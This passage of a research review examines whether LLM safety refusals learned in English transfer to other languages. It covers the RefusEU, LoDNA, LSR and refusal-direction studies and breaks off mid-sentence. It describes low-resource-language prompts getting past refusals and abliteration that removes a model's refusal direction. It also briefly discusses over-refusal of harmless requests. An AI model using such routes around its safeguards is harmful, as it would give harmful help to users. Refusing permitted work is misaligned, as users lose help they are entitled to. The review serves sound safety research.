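| 70B, low-resource | 68.69 | 9.06 | 5.18 | 2.86 | 0.77 |
| 70B, all languages | 67.93 | 5.12 | 2.89 | 2.01 | 0.47 |

For the 70B model, English training removed most of the harmful answers but left about eleven times as many as balanced training did. Almost all of this gap comes from the low-resource languages.

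At 8B, however, the balanced model has the highest average ASR of the four in the paper's results table, although the text describes balanced training as the best option for both sizes. The balanced model is the safest in the high-resource languages but the least safe in the low-resource ones. English-only training gave a lower average ASR with a twelfth of the data.

A separate test suggests the same thing. On RTP-LX, a set of prompts designed to draw toxic text out of a model, the 8B model's average ASR was 18.12% before retraining. English training reduced it to 0.99%, the lowest of the four results, and balanced training reduced it to 2.23%, the highest.

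#### How much of the gain English recovers

One way to judge English-only training is to ask how much of the improvement from balanced training it achieves by itself. For each language, this share is

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{ASR before} - \text{ASR after English only}}{\text{ASR before} - \text{ASR after balanced training}}$$

For the 70B model in Slovenian, this is (73.29 − 19.80)/(73.29 − 1.47), or about 74%. In Portuguese it is (74.15 − 1.36)/(74.15 − 0.00), or about 98%. The results for all the languages other than English are:

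| Language (70B) | ASR before (%) | English only (%) | All twelve (%) | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 76.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 100 |
| French | 55.05 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 99 |
| Polish | 88.93 | 2.12 | 0.55 | 98 |
| Portuguese | 74.15 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 98 |
| German | 49.80 | 1.40 | 0.07 | 97 |
| Czech | 70.07 | 3.19 | 0.47 | 96 |
| Italian | 66.70 | 3.65 | 0.86 | 96 |
| Latvian | 57.29 | 7.50 | 1.13 | 89 |
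| Lithuanian | 50.43 | 8.21 | 0.29 | 84 |
| Slovak | 72.14 | 13.54 | 0.71 | 82 |
| Slovenian | 73.29 | 19.80 | 1.47 | 74 |

The share can make the remaining risk look small. In Slovenian, English training recovers 74% of the gain, but the model still gives harmful answers to about one in five harmful requests, compared with one in 68 after balanced training. Even in Polish, where the share is 98%, English training leaves almost four times as many harmful answers as balanced training.

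With the 8B averages, the share is (59.38 − 2.52)/(59.38 − 3.52), or 102%, so training in English alone worked slightly better than training in all twelve languages.

### One training language at a time

The researchers also trained the 8B model separately on each of the other eleven languages. These runs allow a fairer comparison because every language had the same 2,889 pairs. The table shows some of the results, again as ASR in percent. The last column is the average over all twelve test languages.

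| Trained in | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Slovak | Lithuanian | Latvian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 2.04 | 2.41 | 3.63 | 3.41 | 6.16 | 2.5 |
| French | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 2.26 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 6.09 | 7.30 | 3.5 |
| Spanish | 6.61 | 0.79 | 1.93 | 6.03 | 7.60 | 8.36 | 18.00 | 23.75 | 8.3 |
| Portuguese | 5.29 | 2.07 | 4.86 | 6.41 | 7.81 | 23.71 | 20.93 | 26.07 | 11.5 |
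| Polish | 12.00 | 4.71 | 5.29 | 3.43 | 5.60 | 8.51 | 14.71 | 19.64 | 8.1 |
| Czech | 10.50 | 5.14 | 5.36 | 3.88 | 1.24 | 6.10 | 16.11 | 18.82 | 8.3 |
| Lithuanian | 26.57 | 18.64 | 14.93 | 20.32 | 15.11 | 12.32 | 4.96 | 13.79 | 15.1 |
| Latvian | 35.00 | 26.07 | 22.07 | 33.00 | 23.89 | 18.39 | 18.04 | 8.07 | 20.8 |

English was the best single training language on average, followed by French. In seven of the eleven other languages, training on English refusals worked better than training on refusals in the test language. In Portuguese, for example, the attack success rate was 0.36% after English training and 4.86% after Portuguese training. Training in the test language worked better only for German, French, Czech and Slovenian.

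Transfer was much weaker from Latvian to English than from English to Latvian. English training cut the rate of harmful answers in Latvian by 89% (from 53.89% to 6.16%), while Latvian training cut the rate in English by only 53% (from 74.71% to 35.00%). A shared representation of harm would help transfer in both directions, so this asymmetry suggests that the training language also matters. A model that represents Latvian poorly may learn something narrower from Latvian refusals, such as to refuse when certain Latvian words appear.

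The researchers also report that refusals transfer better between related languages, giving Polish and Czech, and Spanish and Portuguese, as examples. Their evidence is that the two languages in each pair have similar ASRs whichever language the model was trained in, but this could also happen if the two tests were about equally difficult. A more direct check compares how much training in one language helps a related language and an unrelated one, and here the results are mixed. Training in Czech lowered the Polish ASR to 3.88%, well below the 6.03% after training in Spanish, but training in German lowered it further, to 2.89%. The Slovak ASR was lower after training in French (1.87%) than after training in Slovak (5.00%). No Romance, Slavic or Baltic language gained more from training in another language of its group than from training in English.

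### Refusals in the wrong language

The 70B models almost always answered in the language of the prompt (the lowest figure was 86.1%, in Italian after balanced training). The 8B models often did not:

| Test language (8B) | Original Llama (%) | Refusals removed (%) | English only (%) | All twelve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 100.0 | 88.1 | 44.6 | 56.9 |
| French | 99.9 | 97.9 | 95.1 | 22.3 |
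| Portuguese | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Polish | 100.0 | 91.1 | 75.9 | 79.6 |
| Slovak | 99.9 | 73.8 | 23.4 | 62.5 |
| Slovenian | 98.6 | 87.1 | 43.7 | 42.3 |

After English training, only 23.4% of the 8B model's answers to Slovak prompts were in Slovak, compared with 99.5% for Portuguese. Training on English refusals therefore seems to have produced usable refusals in Portuguese.

Balanced training surprisingly harmed language consistency, even though the preferred answer to a French prompt was always in French. The DPO loss may allow this because both answers in a pair are in the language of the prompt, so the loss never compares a French refusal with an English one. The loss can also fall when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more. The lost probability can then go to other answers, including English refusals. The paper does not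 test this explanation.

Switching languages may also help explain why English training left the 8B model safer than the 70B model in low-resource languages. If the small model responds to a Slovak prompt in English, it can use the refusals it learned in English, while the large model has to refuse in Slovak. The single-language runs partly support this. After Italian training, 78.6% of the 8B model's answers to Slovak prompts were in Slovak and 25.32% were harmful, compared with 7.6% and 1.87% after French training. Across the eleven training languages other than Slovak, language consistency and ASR for Slovak prompts correlate at r = 0.74. The same calculation for Slovenian prompts gives only 0.21, so language switching is at best part of the explanation.

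Commercially developed models can show the same pattern. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the lowest attack success rate of the seven unmodified models tested on RefusEU, at most 1.90% in any language. It nearly always refused with the same English sentence, and only 8% of its answers to Portuguese prompts were in Portuguese. Mistral Nemo mostly kept to the user's language but gave harmful answers to between 11% (German) and 43% (Slovenian) of requests.

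### Effects on knowledge and ordinary tasks

Refusal training had almost no effect on the models' factual knowledge. The researchers used Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam available in nine of the twelve languages, and added Chinese and Korean. The 8B model scored an average of 52.35% before retraining and between 52.04% and 52.36% afterwards. The 70B model scored 72.97% before and between 72.73% and 72.88% afterwards. The models did not have to write in the user's language to choose an option, so the exam does not test whether their free-text answers got worse.

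A smaller test, with 50 harmless tasks per language, suggests that they did. The tasks included rephrasing a sentence and writing a polite request, and a judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for correctness. In the low-resource languages, English training lowered the 70B model's average from 4.15 to 3.48 and the 8B model's from 2.05 to 1.14, almost the lowest possible score. With balanced training instead, the averages were 3.31 and 1.71. The exact figures are doubtful, because a dozen of the 8B model's correctness scores are identical to its scores for fluency, a separate measure. But if the overall pattern is right, the 8B model is safe in Slovak or Latvian partly because it does most tasks poorly in those languages.

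The researchers did not measure how often the retrained models refused harmless requests. ASR does not capture this, since a model that refused everything would have an ASR of 0%. Every prompt in the training data was harmful and every preferred answer was a refusal, so the training did not penalize refusing harmless requests.

### Data quantity and earlier safety training

Balanced training differs from English training in both the number of languages and the amount of data. If it did better only because it had twelve times as many pairs, the result would be weak evidence about transfer. Separating the two effects would require training on 34,668 English pairs, or on a balanced set with only about 240 pairs per language.

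The other 70B runs suggest that the amount of data is not the whole explanation. Training on the six high-resource languages used six times as much data as English alone, and reduced ASR in Slovenian from 19.80% to 11.14%. Balanced training used only twice as much data as that, and reduced ASR to 1.47%. Adding Slovenian and the other low-resource languages probably made most of this difference. Developers may not need to write refusals in each language to get this benefit, since some methods work with translated or unlabelled text.

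The effect of model size is also hard to isolate. The two starting models were separate releases. The rejected answers in the training data came from the 70B model, so it was learning to avoid its own answers, which Zhang and colleagues considered essential in their experiments with CroCo. The 8B model was learning to avoid another model's answers. The 70B model may also have had fewer training steps, because its runs used 24 processors and the 8B runs used 12, with the same settings for each processor. If each processor worked on different pairs, as is usual, English training updated the 70B model's weights about 180 times and the 8B model's about 360 times.

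Random variation between runs may be large too. The 70B model trained without English had an ASR of 8.25% in Polish, although its data included all the Polish pairs, compared with 0.55% for the balanced model and 2.12% for the model trained only on English. English pairs may be unusually important for Polish, but a single unlucky run could produce the same result, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The paper also reports two different Polish ASRs for the original Llama 8B, 2.25% in one results table and 13.21% in another. Differences of about a percentage point between the 8B runs are therefore weak evidence for any ranking of the four training sets.

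A deeper problem is that Meta's alignment training had already taught both models to refuse, and removing the refusals may have left much of that learning intact. The English examples could then be restoring old refusals in Slovenian rather than teaching new ones, and the experiment would overstate how well English training works on a model that has never learned to refuse.

If retraining only revived old refusals, each model should end up close to the original Llama. The 8B model became much safer than the original in low-resource languages, with an average ASR of 3.29% after English training, compared with 18.49% for the original. So the training added something, even if that was partly a tendency to switch languages. The 70B model did not fully return to its original level. Its ASR in Slovenian was 19.80%, compared with 7.43% for the original. Revival could still account for much of the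 initial drop from around 70% in both models.

### English and bilingual fine-tuning tested in Italian

English refusals transferred fairly well to Italian, a high-resource language, in both RefusEU models, but this does not guarantee that models are safe in Italian. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) tested 39 models with about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages (English, French, German, Italian and Spanish) and found inconsistent safety even among these.

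In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) compared English-only with bilingual safety SFT on small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Most of the models were less safe in Italian than in English. English-only SFT sometimes failed to make them safer in Italian, and it made some models worse.

Adding Italian data did not reliably solve the problem. Bilingual SFT repeatedly did worse than the other remedies, while changing the instructions in the prompt was generally effective. These findings go against a simple reading of RefusEU's 70B results, that training on more languages makes a model safer.

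The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Wu and Brandao used models that still refused harmful requests, so there was less room for improvement and more to damage. They also used SFT, while RefusEU used DPO. SFT did more damage than DPO in the CroCo experiments, so the method may account for some of the difference.

### Toxicity reduction from English preferences

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) had earlier found strong transfer from English on a related task, using DPO to make models write less toxic text. The models were trained on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. Li, Yong and Bach describe their starting models as base models, which would mean the models had learned few refusals that the training could bring back.

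They tested the models on around 1,000 RTP-LX prompts in each of 17 languages. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt, and Perspective API scored them for toxicity. The table gives the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Before English DPO (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
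| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

These figures are not comparable with an ASR, because a prompt counts as a failure if any of its 25 continuations is toxic. If each continuation independently had a 1% chance of being toxic, about 22% of prompts would count as failures (1 − 0.99²⁵). The drop was smaller in the four larger models, probably because the researchers trained less than 2% of those models' parameters to save computing power.

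Li and colleagues also looked for the cause inside mGPT and identified 36 of its 196,608 neurons that promote toxic words, often words of similar meaning in several languages. When they lowered the activity of these neurons by hand, average toxicity in the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. English DPO training lowered the activity of the same neurons for prompts in every language. This is direct evidence that training in one language transfers because it acts on parts of the model that many languages share.

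Refusals may not transfer equally well. A model can become less toxic by avoiding certain kinds of words, but neither a harmful request nor its answer has to contain offensive words. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which training against malicious requests transferred poorly, even to Chinese. All six models also wrote less fluent text after the training that reduced their toxicity, as measured by how well another language model could predict the text.

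Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech in the mGPT experiment. To explain the differences, the researchers measured how accurately the model's internal states matched sentences in each language with their English translations. This accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity at r = 0.73. Portuguese was in the group with the highest accuracy and the largest reductions, along with Spanish, Italian, French, German, Dutch and Swedish. Perspective API limited the mGPT experiment to languages with at least a moderate amount of text, and RefusEU contains only European languages, so neither experiment covers the African languages in which other researchers have tested refusals.

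## Refusals in African languages

African languages are a harder test of transfer than the European languages in RefusEU, because models have seen much less text in most of them. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and concluded that safety training in English hardly transfers to them. For most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the refusal signal they produced in English.

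This figure describes the models' internal activity. The paper reports no refusal rates, so the figure does not show that the models refuse one tenth as often as in English.

### The LoDNA dataset

The prompts in the new dataset, LoDNA, come from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a model should decline. The researchers ran them through Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the results to produce literal translations. The native speakers, all co-authors of the paper, then rewrote each prompt the way people in their own community would phrase it. Each literal prompt therefore has a localised partner with the same harmful intent. Some changes are small, and in one published Swahili pair only one adjective differs.

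The paper's text does not give the number of prompts per language. The main results cover three open models of seven to eight billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A fourth model, AfriqueQwen-8B, appears only in part of the analysis. It had extra pretraining on African languages but no safety training.

### Reading refusal from hidden states

When a model answers a harmful request in Twi, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. The model's internal activity can help distinguish these cases. Measuring this activity also requires no judge model, which is useful because judge models are unreliable in languages like Twi.

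Each layer of a model computes a hidden state for every token, which is a list of several thousand numbers in models of this size. The hidden state of a prompt's last token is especially informative because the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer.

Oppong and colleagues first passed safe and unsafe English prompts through each model and recorded the last token's hidden state at layer 16, about halfway through. They averaged the states of the safe prompts and those of the unsafe prompts, and subtracted the first average from the second. The result is the English refusal direction, r_en. Next, they did the same with safe and unsafe prompts in another language, such as Hausa, to get r_ha. Finally, they calculated how much of the English direction was present in the Hausa one:

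$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\mathrm{en}}\cdot r_{\mathrm{ha}}}{r_{\mathrm{en}}\cdot r_{\mathrm{en}}}\times 100\%$$

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the products. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, with r_en = (4, 0) and r_ha = (1, 3). The retained component is then (4 × 1 + 0 × 3)/(4 × 4 + 0 × 0), or 25%. The model does distinguish safe from unsafe Hausa prompts, but mostly through the second number, which it doesn't use for this in English. A low retained component can therefore mean that the signal points in a different direction, not that it is missing.

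These are the results in percent, with the literal version first and the localised version second:

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

Eleven of the twelve combinations are below 10%. The exception is Swahili in Llama, and the native speakers who read the models' answers also found Llama's refusals better in Swahili than in the other African languages. Half of the figures for literal prompts are negative, which means that unsafe prompts differ from safe ones slightly in the opposite direction from English.

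Localisation made little difference. It lowered the retained component in ten of the twelve combinations, but by only about one point on average and 3.2 points at most (Hausa in Qwen). The results have no margins of error, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The experiment is also a weak test of cultural differences if many of the localised prompts differ from the literal ones by only a word or two.

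#### Problems with the comparison

The safe prompts in Hausa and Swahili came from one collection of instructions, those in Amharic came from another, and those in Twi came from a set of English sentences with Twi translations. The Twi direction, calculated by subtracting the safe average from the unsafe one, therefore partly reflects the difference between ordinary sentences and requests. This alone could make it look unrelated to the English direction.

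The study also has no second language in which the models are known to refuse well, so it is unclear what retained component to expect when transfer succeeds. Oppong and colleagues argue that no suitable language exists for models of this size, but either Polish or Thai would have been a useful comparison. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the same Llama model complied with only 9.1% of harmful requests in Polish and 10.0% in Thai.

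#### The probability of a stock refusal

To connect the hidden states with behaviour, Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely the models were to begin an answer with one of several stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent, "Samahani". Averaged over the models, the probabilities were:

| Language | Literal prompts (%) | Localised prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.18 | 0.16 |
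| Hausa | 3.57 | 3.95 |
| Swahili | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Twi | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The paper concludes that the models fail to start a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. That does not follow, because the paper measures only the probability of specific phrases and counts a refusal in any other words as zero. Llama's published Swahili refusals, for example, begin with "Sina uwezo" ("I am not able"). The paper also gives no figure for English, where the probability of these exact phrases might be low too.

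The two kinds of evidence do not agree well either. Hausa has by far the highest probability of a stock refusal, although its hidden states show some of the weakest transfer. A second version of the measure, which corrects for the number of tokens in each phrase, ranks Amharic first and Twi last. This ranking may reflect tokenization more than safety, because once a model has written the first of an Amharic word's many tokens, the next ones are easy to predict.

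### Refusal Centroid Drift in the LSR benchmark

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, measured refusals directly, in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Igala has about two million speakers and is absent from the major multilingual benchmarks. The test, Linguistic Safety Robustness (LSR), has 14 harmful requests per language, each with an English counterpart. Faruna ran it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 and summarised the loss with a measure called Refusal Centroid Drift (RCD):

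$$\mathrm{RCD}(L) = 1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{\mathrm{EN}}}$$

R_L is the refusal rate in language L, and R_EN is the rate in English. An RCD of 0 means the model refuses as often in L as in English, and an RCD of 1 means it never refuses in L. Dividing by the English rate makes it possible to compare models that refuse at different rates in English. For example, a fall from 90% to 45% and a fall from 40% to 20% both give an RCD of 0.5.

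The RCDs in Faruna's results table do not follow this formula. They are the English rate minus the other rate:

| Language | Refusal rate (%) | RCD as printed | RCD from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yoruba | about 55 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The order is the same either way, and Faruna links it to how much text is available in each language. But with 14 requests, a single answer changes the refusal rate by seven points, so the gap between Hausa and Igala may be due to one answer.

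The drop from English is much larger than that, but Faruna's method probably exaggerates it. A program searched for English phrases such as "cannot assist" and counted most answers without them as compliance, so it would normally miss a refusal written in Yoruba. It also counted any answer shorter than 20 words as a refusal, which is an error in the other direction. The English requests were blunt, while the others had a cultural framing, so some of the drop may come from the framing and not the language.

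Faruna calculated RCD from answers alone, so despite its name, it does not measure the centre of any group of hidden states. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, a later paper on the same four languages, examined hidden states in other models. It reports that the refusal mechanism is present but fails to activate when the request is in one of these languages. Oppong and colleagues instead think that harmful prompts in African languages mostly do not reach the region of hidden states that English safety training created.

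### Whether languages share a safety signal

Wang and colleagues made the strongest claim that refusals carry over between languages. They calculated refusal directions from PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless prompts in English and 13 machine-translated versions. The directions were roughly parallel across languages, and a direction from English, German, Chinese or Thai affected refusals in all the other languages.

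The claim covers only what the researchers call safety-aligned languages, in which a model already refuses reliably. Yoruba was the exception. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. When the researchers strengthened the English refusal direction inside Gemma 2 9B, compliance fell to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba it fell only from 58% to 28%.

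One language cannot show whether this exception is typical, so Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the English direction reduced these rates to about 1%, 41% and 43%. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. The English direction has some effect in every language tested, but directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect on refusals in any language.

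Ivanova also found that how closely the directions match the English one depends on the layer. At layer 30, where the English signal was clearest, the Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. The match was best at around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. Measuring at a single layer, as in LoDNA's main results, can therefore miss a signal present at other layers.

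#### Safety features in eight languages

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used a finer-grained method, the sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They searched every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B for features that predict whether the model's answer will be harmful or harmless. The study covered English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi, none of which is in LoDNA or LSR.

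In all three models, the early layers contained almost no information about safety and the late layers contained the most. In Llama, the features that predict a harmful answer peaked before those that predict a harmless one in five of the eight languages, and in Qwen they did so in six. In Gemma, the order was reversed in five languages.

Languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, earlier than the layers where the safety signals were strongest. In Llama and Qwen, the safety features in the late layers also overlapped with the features that identify the prompt's language, while in Gemma the two kinds remained mostly separate. English was the most isolated of the eight languages, which is surprising given how well refusals learned in English carry over to many others.

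These results are compatible with a common refusal direction. Wang and colleagues compared averages over many prompts, mostly around the middle of the network, and asked whether harmful and harmless prompts differ in the same way in each language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar searched every layer for individual features that predict the answer. Harmful and harmless prompts can differ along the same overall direction in two languages even if the features that make up that direction are not identical. A model could also detect harm in the same way across languages in its middle layers, while the later steps that produce its answer depend more on the language. Neither study tested this second possibility directly.

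#### Recognising harm without acting on it

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines the difference between recognising harm and refusing. The researchers extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each. They tested the same three models as Upadhyaya and Sikdar. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests.

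| Model | High-resource languages (%) | Low-resource languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 |

They then calculated a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored each prompt by how far its hidden state lay along it. They measured how well the scores separated harmful and harmless prompts using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the worst low-resource results were far above chance, including in languages where the model rarely refused.

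The level of the scores did change. Suppose a model refuses when the score is above 6, and English prompts score about 10 if harmful and 2 if harmless. If the corresponding scores in Swahili are 5 and −1, the two groups are still easy to tell apart, but the harmful prompts score too low to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues found this kind of downward shift in all three models. Raising the signal restored many of the missing refusals, but not all.

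This seems to contradict the LoDNA results, but a small retained component can go together with a high AUC. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the averages are a distance d apart, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If d is ten times σ in English, the AUC is practically 1. A language that keeps only 20% of this distance still has an AUC of 0.92, and one that keeps 10% has an AUC of 0.76.

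A negative retained component is harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' results, because it means that harmful prompts score lower than safe ones on average, which in this model gives an AUC below 0.5. LoDNA reports negative values for literal Amharic prompts in Llama and for literal Amharic and Swahili prompts in Qwen. Aziz and colleagues found good separation in the same models and languages.

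The most likely reason is the choice of safe prompts. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless prompts into every language, so the text came from the same source in each. They also tested which layer of each model gave the direction the most effect on refusals, and used that layer (10 in Llama and 15 in Qwen). Their study is the better evidence on whether the models detect harm in Swahili and Amharic.

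PolyRefuse takes its harmful and harmless prompts from different English collections, which also differ in topic and style. Some of the separation between them may therefore reflect topic and style rather than harm. A stricter test would use harmful and harmless requests about the same situation.

### Unsafe answers and answers that miss the question

A model that does not understand a request cannot refuse it for the right reason, and it may not be able to give a harmful answer either. The effect of this on a safety score depends on how the test counts irrelevant and garbled answers. Take an invented model that receives 100 harmful requests in each of two languages:

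| Language | Refusals | Harmful answers | Irrelevant or garbled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Hausa | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The attack success rate is 9% in English and 20% in Hausa. Counting everything except a refusal as compliance changes these figures to 10% and 80%. Counting every failure to help as a refusal gives refusal rates of 91% in English and 80% in Hausa, which makes the model look almost as safe in Hausa as in English. Among answers that engage with the request, either by refusing or by helping, 9% are harmful in English and 50% in Hausa. This last comparison comes closest to showing whether refusal training transferred.

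Ivanova measured the problem in Belarusian, which Qwen handles fairly well. Before any intervention, Qwen complied with 24% of the requests by the first kind of count, but only 16% of the answers were harmful.

#### XSafety and its check on comprehension

The problem already appeared in tests with XSafety, which Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *All Languages Matter* and describe as the first multilingual safety benchmark. The harmlessness scores that Yong and colleagues re-examined come from this study. All four models tested gave more unsafe answers outside English. ChatGPT's rate was 1.0% in English and averaged 15.9% in other languages.

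The researchers chose ten widely spoken languages that they thought the models could handle, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa. They report that ChatGPT understood requests and wrote coherent answers in Hindi and Bengali, but they give no comprehension rate. They left Arabic and Bengali out of the Llama 2 tests because the model did not support them, yet they tested Vicuna, an open model built on Meta's Llama, in both. Vicuna's unsafe rates were 56.6% in Arabic and 81.6% in Bengali, among its highest, though some of those answers may have been confused rather than harmful.

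Their grading could not rule this out. ChatGPT judged English translations of the answers, and three human annotators agreed with its verdict in 88.5% of 1,400 cases. GPT-4 graded some of the same answers too strictly. In 100 cases where it disagreed with ChatGPT, it had labelled 70 safe answers as unsafe.

#### Evidence from African languages

Confused answers are common in the languages that LoDNA covers. Native speakers found that the models repeated themselves, copied the prompt or switched language. Qwen mistook one Twi prompt for Wolof and replied in French. It replied to an Amharic prompt in Chinese. AfriqueQwen inserted a Bible reference into a Twi answer.

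Oppong and colleagues cite one Mistral answer in Swahili to show that a model can understand a harmful request and still comply. They describe the answer as coherent and grammatical. But according to the note printed with the example, the model had only a limited understanding of the localised prompt and did not understand the literal one.

A model can also look safe because it handles a language poorly. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that, before any safety tuning in Hausa, had a 100% refusal rate on 500 harmful Hausa prompts. A judge model rated 96.2% of these refusals low quality and 0.4% high quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests. It often failed to engage with the prompt, so its refusal rate reflected poor Hausa rather than safety training.

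*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern more widely. Its dataset has around 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages. A language model wrote scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages, then wrote two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations. Models often failed to respond properly to the unsafe requests because the language in their answers was too poor. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance", since the user gets no help but the model has not refused.

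Automatic graders also have trouble with these languages. Azime and colleagues tested how well guard models distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones, using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50%, because the two kinds of prompt are about equally common. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. The researchers also trained refusal detectors on the dataset, and these performed 43.9% better on average than existing ones. Studies that rely on the existing tools may therefore misjudge many answers.

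#### When comprehension is not the problem

Poor comprehension does not explain every failure. In the experiments by Aziz and colleagues, the models' hidden states usually separated harmful from harmless prompts, which would be difficult if the models understood nothing. The models also refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they were not declining everything. This low refusal rate is weaker evidence of comprehension, because a garbled answer also counts as not refusing.

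In some cases the model clearly understood the request and gave a harmful answer. Faruna documents four, one in each language, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful content after refusing the English counterpart. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a review of 207 studies by Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, treats harmful answers and failures to follow instructions as separate problems. It reports that harmful answers rise from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa and Igbo, and that the ability to follow instructions falls by 20 percentage points.

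The balance between the two problems depends on the model. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) covers English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused many English prompts but no Yoruba ones, and GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. According to the paper, a low rate of harmful answers in Yoruba often reflects poor comprehension, so any safety score should be reported with how many prompts the model understood.

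Gemini 2.0 Flash showed high comprehension and gave few harmful answers in all three languages. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused only about 55% of the Yoruba requests in LSR. The newer model may be less safe in Yoruba, but the two studies used different prompts. Faruna's program also recognised a Yoruba refusal only if it was very short or contained one of the English phrases.

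## Unequal effects of the same training on different models and languages

The same training can affect two models very differently. In the RefusEU experiments, after training on English refusals, the 70B model gave almost three times as many harmful answers in low-resource languages as the 8B model. To compare models fairly, researchers have to give them the same prompts in the same languages. They also have to separate the effect of alignment training from general skill, since a model may give poor answers in Thai because it knows little Thai.

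### Safety Gain and Safety Cost

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, with altered versions that mostly no longer refuse. The makers of the altered versions used abliteration, a method that finds the refusal direction in a model's hidden states and changes the weights so that the model can no longer add anything to those states in that direction. Abliteration needs no new training data, so it should leave most of the model's other abilities intact.

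Safety Gain is the drop in unsafe answers due to alignment in language L:

$$\text{Gain}_L = \text{Unsafe}(M_{\text{unaligned}}, L) - \text{Unsafe}(M_{\text{aligned}}, L)$$

Unsafe(M, L) is the ASR of model M in language L, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Safety Cost is the probability that a judge finds the unaligned model's answer more helpful than the aligned model's:

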